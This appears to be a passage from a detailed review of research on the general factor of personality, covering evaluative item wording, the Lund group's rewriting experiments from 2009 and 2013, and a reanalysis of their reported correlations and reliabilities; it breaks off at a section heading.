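# Evaluatively neutralized personality items and the general factor of personality

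## The Big Five, the general factor and evaluative wording

The general factor of personality is a single statistical dimension that links people's answers across all the main traits in a personality questionnaire. People who score high on it describe themselves as more sociable, kind, orderly, calm and curious than people who score low. Psychologists disagree about where the factor comes from. Some think it reflects a real property of people, such as general social effectiveness. Others think it is a by-product of questionnaire wording, because many statements make one answer sound better than its opposite.

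Martin Bäckström, Fredrik Björklund and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden tested the second idea by rewriting the statements in more neutral language, and the general factor shrank. Researchers still disagree about what that result means. The disagreement now also concerns language models, because researchers give them such questionnaires too and have to decide what the answers measure.

### From answers to trait scores

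A self-report questionnaire is a list of short statements, which psychologists call items. The respondent marks how well each one fits, usually on a graded scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most current questionnaires sort their items under five broad traits, the Big Five:

- Extraversion covers energy, boldness and sociability.
- Agreeableness covers kindness and cooperation.
- Conscientiousness covers self-control and diligence.
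- Emotional stability is the reverse of neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious, irritable or low in mood.
- Openness covers curiosity, imagination and willingness to entertain new ideas.

The Big Five Inventory-2 has 60 items, 12 for each trait. *Kill them with kindness*, a study of competitive altruism among women, scored it in the standard way, reversing the answers to 30 items, six per trait, and then taking the mean of the 12 answers for each trait. The reversed items describe the low end of a trait, so reversing them ensures that a high number always means more of the trait. For example, on a five-point scale, a respondent who marks 2 for "I keep to myself at parties" gets a 4 towards extraversion.

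Researchers then check whether people answer a scale's items consistently, usually with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers rise and fall together from person to person. In the altruism study, alpha ranged from 0.85 for agreeableness to 0.93 for neuroticism. Values this high mean that the 12 answers share something, but alpha can't identify what it is. If all 12 statements carry praise or blame, differences in how readily respondents accept praise will raise alpha just as differences in a real trait would.

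### Factors, and a factor above the factors

A correlation measures how closely two scores go together across people, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. A factor is a hypothetical variable that an analyst introduces to account for a set of correlations. A score's loading is its correlation with the factor. If two scores share only one factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings, so two scales that load 0.5 and 0.6 on that factor should correlate at 0.30. Factor analysis starts with the observed correlations and works out the loadings that would produce them.

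Applied to the items of a personality questionnaire, the procedure tends to give five factors, which is where the Big Five get their number. In the original theory the five are independent, so that knowing how orderly someone is tells nothing about how sociable they are. The scales do not behave that way. Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009), in *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, start from this mismatch: the factors correlate although in theory they should not. With neuroticism reversed, the correlations are generally positive, a pattern with the name "positive manifold". Biderman, McAbee and colleagues (2019), in *Validity of evaluative factors from Big Five and HEXACO questionnaires*, put the average at about 0.20. (The HEXACO is a rival scheme with a sixth trait, honesty-humility.)

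That manifold is weak compared with the one for mental ability, where people who do well on one test tend to do well on all the others. In the sample of *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, the ability measures correlated between 0.27 and 0.45, and the personality traits between 0.00 and 0.28. Still, an analyst can factor correlated trait scores again. If all five load in the desirable direction on one further factor, that factor is called a general factor of personality, by analogy with *g*, the general factor of ability. According to *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency*, the first formal test for such a factor used ratings of groups of boys and young men, and its author named the resulting factor *w*, for "will". Interest then lapsed for nearly a century.

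Researchers disagree somewhat about how many factors belong above the Big Five. Digman (1997), in *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five*, analysed factor correlations from 14 studies, five of children and adolescents and nine of adults, and found two higher-order factors. One combined agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and the other combined extraversion and intellect, which is closely related to openness. Van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker (2010), in *The General Factor of Personality*, pooled 212 sets of Big Five correlations from a total of 144,117 people. They found support for the same two factors and for a general factor above them.

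Analysts model the general factor in two ways. In a hierarchical model, it sits above the five traits and affects answers only through them. In a bifactor model, every measure loads on both its own trait and a general factor that is uncorrelated with the traits. The hierarchical model suits the idea of a broad disposition expressed in kindness, order and calm, while the bifactor model suits an influence that acts on answers directly, whatever the trait.

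Neither drawing settles whether a general factor exists. A large first principal component doesn't prove it either, though researchers often treat it as proof. This component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the largest possible share of their variance. Revelle and Wilt (2010) showed this in *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality* by constructing several sets of six variables. Every set had an average correlation of 0.30 and a first component of 2.5 units of variance out of 6, or 42%. In one set, every pair correlated at 0.30, and a general factor accounted for 72% of the variance of the total score. In another, the variables fell into two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group and zero between them, and the general factor accounted for none of the variance. Revelle and Wilt add that five trait scores are too few to determine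 the loadings of a general factor without extra assumptions. They conclude that personality has no general factor.

Ashton, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Higher order factors of personality*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, the underlying traits are independent, but many narrow qualities are blends of two of them. Reliability towards friends, for example, requires both agreeableness and conscientiousness. Scales that contain such blends will correlate even without a higher-order factor. In three samples, this model fitted better than one with higher-order factors, and Ashton and colleagues could select markers of six uncorrelated factors from the HEXACO questionnaire. Blends can therefore explain positive correlations between trait scales without a general trait or evaluative wording.

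### A first link to social desirability

The Lund work began with *Higher-order factors in a five-factor personality inventory* (Bäckström, 2007), which compared a model with two factors above the Big Five to a model with one. Bäckström gave a 100-item questionnaire to 2,019 people over the internet and tested both models by confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies the factors in advance and measures how well they reproduce the observed correlations. The models fitted about equally well, and Bäckström preferred the single factor on the modest ground that it was simpler.

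The more consequential finding was that general factor scores were related to social desirability scores in a subsample of 196 people who had completed both kinds of measure. In their review of this literature, Biderman and colleagues describe the correlations as strong and positive for scales of both self-deception and impression management. Self-deception scales are meant to detect a sincere but flattering view of oneself, and impression management scales to detect deliberate self-presentation to others.

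Such a correlation may mean that the general factor consists of flattering answers. It may also mean that the desirability scales pick up real virtues, since someone who truly is calm, considerate and reliable will also give "too good" answers on them. The scales are themselves self-reports and share the problems of that method. Nearly two decades after the 2007 paper, Dåderman, Eriksson and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding*, still describe it as an open question whether these scales capture distorted answers or substantive traits of self-regulation. Correlating one questionnaire with another was unlikely to settle this. Changing the items themselves offered a more direct test, but it required knowing what to change.

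### Description and evaluation

Trait words usually do two jobs at once. They describe what a person does, and they pass judgement on it. The review *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* illustrates the difference with four words about money:

| | Approving | Disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| Spends a lot | generous | extravagant |
| Spends little | thrifty | stingy |

"Generous" and "extravagant" both describe spending freely, but "generous" is favourable and "extravagant" is unfavourable. "Thrifty" is also favourable, but it describes spending little. A questionnaire that offered only "generous" and "stingy" would confound behaviour with evaluation, because respondents could report spending freely only by praising themselves.

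Items written as full sentences can also be evaluative. Evaluativeness is the extent to which an item's wording signals that one answer is better than another, apart from the behaviour it describes. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they use indirect measures. They can ask raters how desirable it would be to agree with the item, which gives its social desirability, or they can look at how people describe themselves on it. Bäckström and Björklund (2013), in *Social desirability in personality inventories*, favour the second measure and call it item popularity. It is the mean self-rating in a population, after reversal, compared with the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, an item with a mean above 2 is popular.

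By that standard, many established questionnaires contain a lot of popular items. Bäckström and Björklund note that in the published norms for the NEO-PI-R and the HEXACO-100, the means of many scales lie almost one standard deviation from the midpoint. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.) But popularity is an imperfect sign of evaluative wording. An item about kindness could have a mean above the midpoint because most people are fairly kind. Popularity would be suspicious if it were connected with respondents' wish to look good, and that connection is central to the Lund explanation.

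### Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair

Bäckström and Björklund explain the effect of evaluative wording with two imaginary respondents, Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair, who are about equally extraverted. Jill answers each item according to the behaviour it describes. Jack also notices how favourably other people would view the item, and he lets that influence his answer. The two give the same rating when an item is neutrally worded, but Jack rates himself higher when the wording implies approval.

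The distortion requires both an evaluatively worded item and a person who wishes to look good. Evaluative wording doesn't change Jill's answers because she lacks that wish, and Jack's wish doesn't change his answers to neutrally worded items. The wish need not be conscious. In this literature, socially desirable responding covers both the applicant who is faking and the person who sincerely thinks too well of himself.

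Mixing positive and negative items helps against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with items regardless of their content, because a person with this habit loses on the reversed items what he gains on the positive ones. It does not correct for answers like Jack's. He agrees with "I make friends easily" and disagrees with "I am often late", and after reversal both answers raise his scores. If all five scales contain evaluative items, all five of his scores go up. If some people resemble Jack more than others do, the five scales will then correlate even if the traits do not.

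Bäckström and Björklund allow that the traits may also correlate because they are truly related, but they set that possibility aside since their study concerns items rather than people.

### The model in figures

A small model makes the size of the effect calculable. For each trait scale, let

score = *a* × trait + *b* × enhancement + error.

*a* is the weight of the trait that the scale is meant to measure, and *b* is the weight of enhancement, the person's readiness to answer in the approved direction. Scores, traits and enhancement all have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. The five traits are independent of one another and of enhancement, and the errors are independent of one another, the traits and enhancement. The interaction enters through *b*, which increases as the wording becomes more evaluative and would be zero in a perfectly neutral scale.

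Take two scales, extraversion (E) and conscientiousness (C):

E score = *a* × extraversion + *b* × enhancement + error₁

C score = *a* × conscientiousness + *b* × enhancement + error₂

Because the scores have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is the average, over all people, of the product of the two lines. Multiplying out gives nine terms. Eight of them pair variables that are independent, such as extraversion with conscientiousness or enhancement with an error, and these average to zero. The one that survives is *b* × enhancement times *b* × enhancement. Its average is *b*² times the variance of enhancement, which is 1. So

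correlation between scales of different traits = *b*².

Because the weight *a* has dropped out, the link between the scales depends only on enhancement, however well or badly each scale measures its own trait. The sign of *b* does not matter either, as long as it is the same in both scales.

When five standardized scales all correlate at *r*, their first principal component is proportional to their sum. The sum has a variance of 5 + 20*r*, because each scale contributes 1 and each of the 20 ordered pairs contributes *r*. Scaling the weights so that their squares sum to 1 divides this variance by 5, giving 1 + 4*r*. The total variance of the five scales is 5, so the first component accounts for (1 + 4*r*) / 5 of it.

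| Weight of enhancement, *b* | Correlation between scales, *b*² | First component, share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.27 | 42% |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 20% |

The values of *b* are illustrative, but 0.27 and 0.09 are the mean correlations that Bäckström and Björklund report for a standard questionnaire and a rewritten one. Because the correlation in the model depends on the square of *b*, it falls by two thirds when *b* falls by only a little over two fifths. A questionnaire whose scales hardly correlate can therefore still contain a fair amount of enhancement.

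Suppose Jack is one standard deviation above Jill in enhancement and equal to her on all five traits. If *b* is 0.52, he will on average outscore her by about half a standard deviation on each scale. On the sum of all five, he leads by 0.8 standard deviations, because enhancement adds up across the scales while the separate traits and errors partly cancel. If *b* is 0.30, his lead on the sum is still almost 0.6 standard deviations.

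The bottom row of the table needs careful reading because even five unrelated scales produce a first component of 20%. Each scale contributes a fifth of the variance, and the first component must account for at least that much. A first component said to explain 42% of personality is therefore only 22 percentage points above the minimum. Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, write that the general factor typically explains between 20% and 60% of the variance in the underlying traits. If their measure is a first component of five scales, the lower end of that range indicates no general factor.

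The share also depends on how many variables go into the analysis. *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing* (2020), another Lund study, compared two sets of items, one about how competently people do things and one without such content. For the competence-related items, the first component explained 45% of the variance across the five trait scales but 18% across the individual items. For the other items, it explained 37% and 15%. Shares from different studies are therefore comparable only when the number and kind of variables match.

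With a single value of *b*, the model predicts that all ten correlations among the five scales will be equal. In the standard questionnaire of the 2013 study, they ranged from 0.02, between openness and conscientiousness, to 0.59, between extraversion and openness. The model still does not fit if *b* differs from scale to scale. If enhancement were the only link between the scales, the squared weight for extraversion would have to equal 0.59 × 0.32 / 0.02, where 0.32 is the correlation of extraversion with conscientiousness. That is more than 9, and a squared weight cannot exceed 1. Individual correlations are imprecise because the sample had only 127 people, but the more likely explanation is that something else also links extraversion and openness, as Digman's second factor would predict.

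*Toward an explanation of cultural differences in subjective well-being* used a related structural model of Big Five self-ratings, with one factor for "halo", a person's general positive bias about themselves, and separate higher-order factors for true personality variance. This model is more realistic than the two-term equation above, but how much of the observed correlations it attributes to bias and how much to substance depends on its assumptions. An experiment that changes the wording of items can alter the bias while, with luck, leaving the substance unchanged.

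### What should happen when the items change

The main alternative to enhancement as an explanation is a real superordinate trait. Suppose that such a trait contributes to all five scales with weight *g*, independently of enhancement. By the same multiplication as before, two scales of different traits now correlate at *g*² + *b*². A questionnaire study measures only this total, so the correlation of 0.27 in the standard version could be all *g*², all *b*², or any mixture.

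Evaluative neutralization rewords items so that the desirable answer is harder to spot. If a real trait links the five scales and the new items still describe the same behaviour, the correlations between the scales should not change, because kind people would still tend to be orderly and calm. The correlations should also persist if they come from blended content, as Ashton and colleagues suppose, provided that the blends survive the rewriting. Persistent correlations would thus count against the enhancement account without proving that a general trait exists. If evaluative wording links the scales, the correlations should fall, and with thorough rewriting they should approach zero.

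A third possibility, between these two, is that rewriting removes part of the trait along with the positive evaluation. Björklund and Bäckström's instructions to the students who rewrote their items gave the example of changing "Love to help others" to "Have a need to help others". The new version is less flattering, but it also describes something different, since someone who helps gladly and without compulsion could accept the first sentence and reject the second. If warmth towards others is part of both agreeableness and what agreeableness shares with the other traits, the new item has lost some of that shared content.

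The same worry applies to competence. The 2020 Lund study points out that many items describe how well a person does something as well as how often, such as "Get chores done right away" and "Stays optimistic after experiencing a setback." Removing the approval from such items without also removing the competence is hard. Whether competence belongs in a personality trait is contested, but for those who think it does, a neutral item is incomplete. Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu similarly argue that removing the desirable component from items probably also makes them worse at predicting outcomes such as job performance.

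Put into the terms of the model, a fall from 0.27 to 0.09 is compatible with several histories:

| What links the scales | Standard items: real trait + wording | Rewritten items: real trait + wording |
|---|---|---|
| Real trait, and the content survives | 0.27 + 0 = 0.27 | 0.27 + 0 = 0.27 |
| Wording, and the rewriting removes most of it | 0 + 0.27 = 0.27 | 0 + 0.09 = 0.09 |
| Both, and the rewriting removes only wording | 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27 | 0.09 + 0 = 0.09 |
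| Real trait, and the rewriting deletes content | 0.27 + 0 = 0.27 | 0.09 + 0 = 0.09 |

A fall in the correlations rules out only the top row. The other three rows produce identical figures but give completely different accounts of what the general factor was.

Measurement error is another possible explanation that has to be excluded. Items that people find vague or clumsy produce noisier answers, and noise weakens every correlation. Observed correlations shrink in proportion to the reliability of the scales, the share of their variance that is not error. If reliability dropped from 0.85 to 0.70 in all five scales, a correlation of 0.27 would fall to about 0.22 with no change in either the traits or the enhancement. Reliability would have to drop much further to reduce the correlation to 0.09 on its own, and that drop would be visible in Cronbach's alpha.

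Researchers can check for noise using the questionnaire alone, but lost content is harder to detect that way. If rewriting has removed only praise, the neutral scales should still agree closely with the old scales for the same trait, and should predict acquaintances' reports and people's actual behavior about as well. If it has removed part of the trait, the neutral scales should be worse at predicting outcomes that depend on the missing part. However, acquaintances also praise and blame, so a standard scale may agree with their reports partly for that reason.

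## The first rewriting experiments, 2009 and 2013

The first of the Lund group's rewriting experiments forms the second half of its 2009 paper on five-factor inventories. In the first half, Bäckström and colleagues examined three Big Five questionnaires. A single general factor accounted for almost all the variance that the five factors had in common, and this factor was related to social desirability. They then rephrased the items of one questionnaire in simple ways. The new items were substantially less desirable, yet the answers still sorted into the same five factors. (Lund University's catalogue lists the third author as Magnus Lindén, while later Lund papers cite him as Larsson.)

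The comparison of three questionnaires broadens Bäckström's 2007 result. The general factor in one questionnaire might come from its writers' habits, but three questionnaires are less likely to share those habits. Still, this is the same kind of evidence as before, and it doesn't settle whether the factor reflects people flattering themselves or real virtue.

People who scored low on social desirability answered the original and neutral items in much the same way, while people who scored high answered them quite differently. The story of Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair predicts this, since only Jack has a reason to change his answers when the flattering wording is removed. The result also counts against the idea that the new items describe different behaviour, because that should have changed Jill's answers too.

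It doesn't remove the suspicion, though. If desirability scales partly measure real virtue, the high scorers include people who truly delight in helping, and those people would hesitate to agree with an item when "love" becomes "need". A more mundane possibility is that high scorers tend to give ratings far from the midpoint, so their ratings will move back towards it on any item that is weaker or vaguer than the original, while low scorers who are already near the midpoint have less far to move.

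A better test would leave people as they are and change their motive. Persson and Rosén-Lidholm (2009) tried this in a Lund bachelor's thesis, *Effekten av neutrala påståenden på social önskvärdhet i självskattningsformulär*, in which 150 students answered 50 original and 50 neutral items. One group got no special instructions, another had to answer honestly, and a third had to imagine a recruitment setting. The recruitment setting shifted answers to the neutral items less than answers to the originals. If the groups were otherwise alike, real virtue can't easily explain that difference. However, the Lund group later collected its own data on faking, and Bäckström concedes in *Value Neutral Items Increase the Theoretical Relevance and Practical Usefulness*, the final report of a 2010–2015 project, that these data gave no clear results and stayed unpublished. There is therefore little evidence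 so far that neutral items are less affected by a job applicant's wish to impress.

### Item popularity as a warning sign

To neutralize a questionnaire, researchers must first find the items that need it. Asking raters how desirable each item sounds takes time and a second group of people. Bäckström and Björklund proposed in 2013 that researchers can instead identify these items by their mean self-ratings, which every questionnaire study already has.

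A small extension of the enhancement model shows why that might work. Let the average rating of an item be

mean = *m* + *b* × *h*,

where *m* is the average that people like Jill would give, *b* is again the weight of enhancement in the answers, and *h* is the average level of enhancement in the population, counted from Jill's level as zero. If *h* is above zero, more evaluative wording pushes the mean up. The item also becomes more closely correlated with measures of enhancement, because people like Jack now stand out on it. Across a large set of items, popularity and the link with desirability should therefore rise together.

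Bäckström and Björklund tested this in three groups of Swedish speakers, most of them visitors to a website who took part for free and saw their results afterwards. One group answered the IPIP-NEO, which imitates the commercial NEO-PI-R with items from the International Personality Item Pool. Another answered the AB5C, which has 486 items from the same pool, and the third answered Goldberg's markers, which are 100 single adjectives. The respondents also completed one scale for self-deception and one for impression management.

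After reversing the negative items, Bäckström and Björklund calculated each item's mean rating, its correlation with each of the two desirability scales, and its loading on the first principal component of the whole inventory. They then correlated the mean ratings with the other three values, using items rather than people as the unit of analysis.

| Inventory | People | Self-deception | Impression management | First component |
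|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPIP-NEO | 1,698 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| AB5C | 1,388 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Adjective markers | 878 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

All nine correlations are positive, as the model requires. The average IPIP-NEO item had a mean of 2.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, so its items were generally popular. Some traits get higher ratings than others regardless of wording, so Bäckström and Björklund also compared items within the same trait. Within traits, the correlations with the two desirability scales were mostly stronger, at 0.54 and 0.41 in the IPIP-NEO and 0.59 and 0.65 among the adjectives. Their figure of 0.30 for the first component of the IPIP-NEO after this adjustment looks wrong, because the same correlation is at least 0.46 within every trait.

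Popularity is still a rough guide. A correlation of 0.37 means the two quantities share 14% of their variance across items, and even 0.50 means only 25%. Much of the remaining variance is presumably *m*, since some behaviour is simply common. Conversely, an item about exceptional courage could be very flattering and still have a mean near the midpoint, because few people dare to claim it. The desirability scales are imperfect too. Most people are fairly decent, so if the scales partly measure decency, items about decency will be popular and will correlate with the scales even without any enhancement.

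The relation is also curved, and at very high means the link with desirability stops growing and weakens somewhat. Allowing for this curve explained up to 5.9% more of the variance. The curve may partly reflect a ceiling effect, since people's ratings have little room to differ when nearly everyone marks the top of the scale. When Bäckström and Björklund adjusted for the spread of the ratings, the curves mostly became flatter, though several remained significant. Filtering items by popularity would therefore catch many evaluative items but might overestimate how evaluative the most popular ones are.

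### Seventy students rewrite a questionnaire

The second study of 2013 tested whether rewriting requires expertise. Bäckström and Björklund recruited 88 psychology undergraduates, of whom 70 produced enough items to be useful. Each student had 15 minutes to rewrite ten items for one trait from the IPIP-100, which has 20 items for each of the Big Five.

The students read in their written instructions that people react to how desirable an item sounds. They were to make each item sound less desirable or, if it was reversed, more desirable. They were also advised to write an item that they themselves would find less desirable, tone down or work around approving adjectives, keep the item's original direction, and remember whether it was reversed. The only example was the change from "Love to help others" to "Have a need to help others".

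*When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019), a post on psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, provides an independent estimate of how evaluative the original sentence is. It fits a model with five independent traits and a separate factor for evaluative bias to answers from an online sample. "Love to help others" loads 0.64 on agreeableness and 0.33 on the evaluative factor. When factors are independent, squared loadings give shares of variance, so agreeableness accounts for about 41% of the variance in answers and evaluation for about 11%. Rewriting the item should remove the evaluative variance while preserving the variance due to agreeableness.

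Reversed items need the opposite treatment. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, a later Lund study, adds a drawback to the desirable item "Like order" by rewriting it as "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order". It rewrites the reversed item "Avoid contact with others" as "Feel at ease even with being alone", so that the undesirable trait has a benefit.

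The students produced 700 new items. Bäckström and Björklund kept the 607 that were comprehensible, grammatical statements about personality, not something like looks or intelligence, and that had not reversed the direction of the original item. They mixed these with the 100 originals and divided them among six forms, which 72 clinical psychology students rated for desirability. If the forms went to equal numbers of raters, only about a dozen people judged each item.

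| Stage | Rewritten items left |
|---|---|
| Written by the students | 700 |
| Unique and acceptable in form | 607 |
| Significantly less desirable than the original | 288 |
| Random draw for the new questionnaire | 99 |
| Ten per trait with means nearest the midpoint | 50 |
| Eight per trait that fitted best with their scale | 40 |

The best measure of how easy the task was is that 288 of the 607 new items, slightly under half, were clearly less desirable than the ones they replaced. A dozen raters can establish only fairly large differences, so some of the other items may have been more neutral as well. Bäckström and Björklund put more weight on the finding that 93 of the 99 items in the new questionnaire had a significantly lower mean than their originals. But all 99 came from the 288 that had already passed a test of lower desirability, so the selection had nearly guaranteed that result.

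Finally, 127 people, mainly undergraduates, rated themselves on the 99 new items and 50 of the original ones in random order. Bäckström and Björklund used these self-ratings to select the ten new items for each trait with means closest to the midpoint. They then dropped the two items from each set of ten that had the lowest correlations with the rest of their scale.

Bäckström and Björklund acknowledge that choosing items near the midpoint makes a scale less precise at the extremes. In item response theory, which models the answer to each item separately, a good scale needs items of different difficulty. For example, an item that hardly anyone agrees with strongly can distinguish a very orderly person from a merely orderly one. They argue, however, that popular items mix trait and evaluation anyway, so the apparent precision of those items at the top is doubtful. They would rather vary the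 situations and behaviours that items describe, and use more steps on the rating scale if finer distinctions are necessary.

### The correlations between the scales

The reported means, 0.27 for the original version and 0.09 for the rewritten one, each summarize ten correlations between scales.

| Pair of traits | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion and openness | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | 0.49 | 0.25 |
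| Extraversion and conscientiousness | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Extraversion and emotional stability | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Conscientiousness and emotional stability | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Conscientiousness and agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Emotional stability and agreeableness | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Openness and agreeableness | 0.15 | −0.22 |
| Openness and emotional stability | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Openness and conscientiousness | 0.02 | −0.27 |
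| **Mean** | **0.27** | **0.07** |
| **Mean ignoring the sign** | **0.27** | **0.18** |

Averaging the original column reproduces 0.27, but averaging the rewritten column gives 0.07, not 0.09. All ten correlations fell, a consistent result for so small a study. Three of them became negative, however, and partly cancel the positive ones in the mean. If the sign is ignored, the rewritten scales still correlate at 0.18 on average. Some of that would arise by chance, since the same average for ten unrelated pairs in a sample of 127 people would be about 0.07. The scales were therefore still related after rewriting, though no longer all positively.

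The four correlations involving openness account for about 55% of the total fall. The six correlations among extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability all remained positive, but the rewriting reduced their mean from 0.30 to 0.15. The average correlation for the whole questionnaire is near zero partly because openness now correlates negatively with two of these traits.

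The enhancement model can't produce a negative correlation as long as Jack's wish to look good raises his scores on every scale. Perhaps orderly and considerate people really are somewhat less drawn to novelty, and the flattering wording shared by the original items hid this. Or the students may have overcorrected and made some of the new openness items slightly unflattering, so that Jack now rates himself lower on them. The correlation between openness and impression management did fall, from 0.01 to −0.17, although the sample is too small to distinguish −0.17 from zero. The new items may also measure something other than openness, such as restlessness. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

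Bäckström and Björklund found a similar result for the first principal component, which explained 27.8% of the variance in the original version and 19.8% in the rewritten one. The 19.8% is close to the 20% minimum for five scales only by coincidence. They analysed 20 random pairs made from 40 items, and the minimum for 20 variables is much lower.

Based on the correlations above, the first component of the five scales explains about 43% of the variance in the original version, with all five traits contributing in the desirable direction. In the rewritten version it explains about 30%, and openness contributes with the opposite sign, so the component is no longer a general factor of personality. With 127 people, though, its exact make-up is uncertain.

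### Noise, selection and the starting point

The rewritten scales were less reliable than the originals, above all for openness and agreeableness.

| Trait | Reliability, original | Reliability, rewritten | Correlation between the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Openness | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Emotional stability | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
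| Agreeableness | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The drop in reliability must account for some of the fall in the mean correlation. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities estimates what it would be without measurement error. For the original scales, this raises the mean from 0.27 to 0.32. If those error-free correlations had stayed the same and only the reliabilities had dropped to the new values, the mean would have been about 0.23, but the observed mean was 0.07. For measurement error alone to lower it that far, the reliabilities would have had to drop to about 0.22, far below even the 0.52 for openness.

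After the same correction, the mean correlation is 0.09 for the rewritten scales and 0.32 for the originals. But the correction also enlarges the negative correlations. If signs are ignored, the corrected mean is 0.26 for the rewritten scales and 0.32 for the originals, a much smaller difference. Among the four traits other than openness, the corrected mean falls from 0.35 to 0.20. Noise therefore doesn't explain why the positive correlations weakened, but it did make the rewritten scales look more independent than they are.

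Bäckström and Björklund rule out noise with a different argument. Five factors together explained 71.0% of the variance in the original version and 61.4% in the rewritten one. Of this loss of almost 10 percentage points, 8 came from the first component. The other four components together explained 43.2% before and 41.6% after. General noise would have weakened all five by roughly the same proportion, leaving about 24% for the first component and 37% for the rest. Instead, the loss was concentrated in the component that reflects the general factor, as the evaluative account predicts.

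Rewording might also disturb answers in ways that have nothing to do with evaluation. *Can’t Make it Better nor Worse* compared versions of a questionnaire whose items followed the usual rules of item construction or strongly violated them, and found no considerable or consistent effect on reliability or on the fit of the statistical models. Changing the wording therefore seems to do little by itself. But if standard analyses give similar results for good items and deliberately bad ones, respectable reliabilities and a clean five-factor structure are weak evidence that the students' items in the Lund method are good.

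Selection is harder to set aside. The 40 final items were chosen from 700 for their neutrality, first by desirability ratings and then by popularity. Bäckström and Björklund describe no comparable filtering of the original items, so the comparison combines two treatments, rewriting items and choosing neutral ones. The study had no third scale made from the most neutral of the original items, which would have shown how much selection achieves without rewriting. This matters little for the evaluative account, on which neutral items should weaken the correlations however one obtains them, but it matters more for the claim that rewriting in particular weakens them.

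The starting point of 0.27 also looks high. In the online sample that Replication Index analysed, scales from the IPIP-100 had an average correlation of about 0.17 with neuroticism reversed. Extraversion and openness correlated at 0.13 there, compared with 0.59 in Lund. The samples differed in language and recruitment, and the Lund study used only half the original items, so the results need not agree. But a correlation in a sample of 127 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.17, and the original version may by chance have been unusually cohesive. If so, a second administration would have started from a lower correlation, with less room to fall.

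However, the same people answered both versions in one sitting, so a difference between samples can't explain the fall. And if respondents tried to answer "Love to help others" and its neutral version consistently, that would have made the results more alike and hidden part of the effect.

In *Criterion validity is maintained when items are evaluatively neutralized*, Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2014) again found lower correlations between factors in the neutral version, this time with a full-scale inventory. The group has since published a 120-item neutral questionnaire and compared it with the IPIP-NEO in *The NB5I* (Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues, 2023).

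### How closely the new scales matched the old ones

If the rewritten items still measured the Big Five, people should have ranked in much the same order on both versions. The correlations between versions ranged from 0.60 to 0.84, but the paper is inconsistent about which trait had the lowest. In the text, Bäckström and Björklund report 0.84 for agreeableness and 0.60 for emotional stability, and single out emotional stability as the weak match. Their table of correlations reverses the two values.

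The table is probably right. In the factor analysis, agreeableness was the only trait whose new items failed to group uniquely on their own factor, which fits a scale that had drifted from its original. Correcting for unreliability also supports the table, since the correlation between the new and original scales rises to 0.97 for emotional stability but only to 0.76 for agreeableness. Those for extraversion and openness rise to slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation but sometimes results from sampling error.

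The difference matters, even if it is a misprint, because the "Love to help others" example belongs to agreeableness. If the agreeableness scale changed most, the students may have followed the example and replaced warmth with something closer to compulsion. Or the scale may have been the most evaluative to begin with, and so had the most evaluative content to remove.

High agreement between the two versions of a scale can't confirm that rewriting removed enhancement. If the weight of enhancement in an extraversion scale with the reliabilities in the table dropped from 0.52 to 0.30, as in the first section's model, the two versions would still correlate at about 0.97 once corrected for noise, because most of the reliable variance in both is the trait. Agreement near 1 is therefore compatible with either a considerable loss of enhancement or hardly any. Low agreement, however, can reveal that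 a scale has lost its trait.

### Emotional stability and the desirability scales

Bäckström and Björklund correlated both versions with scales for self-deception and impression management. The mean correlation with self-deception fell from 0.43 to 0.24, and the mean correlation with impression management fell from 0.28 to 0.18. Conscientiousness improved most clearly, with its correlation falling from 0.29 to 0.05 for self-deception and from 0.41 to 0.18 for impression management. Agreeableness's correlation with self-deception fell from 0.29 to 0.00, but its correlation with impression management fell only from 0.49 to 0.36. The changes for extraversion were smaller. About a third of the average improvement on impression management came from openness moving from a zero to a negative correlation.

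Rewriting did not improve the emotional stability scale. Its correlation with self-deception was 0.58 in the original version and 0.66 in the rewritten one, and its correlation with impression management stayed at 0.35. Yet its new items had passed the same two tests of neutrality as the items for the other traits.

The students may have failed to neutralize the items for this trait. It is hard to describe calm and worry without implying that calm is better, and raters comparing a new item with its original may have judged it less desirable even though it was still desirable enough for Jack. Alternatively, the self-deception scale may be flawed. If it counts real calm as self-deception, a good measure of emotional stability should correlate with it however neutral the wording. Bäckström and Björklund consider both explanations and conclude that researchers cannot use such scales to decide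 between them.

The correlations among the traits slightly support the second reading. After rewriting, emotional stability correlated less with all four other traits, and clearly less with three of them. These correlations should have weakened even if its items had stayed as flattering as before, because the other scales had become more neutral. But in that case its correlation with self-deception should have stayed the same, and it rose. The rise is small, however, and with 127 people it could be due to chance.

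## Removing the general factor and restoring it, 2016 and 2020

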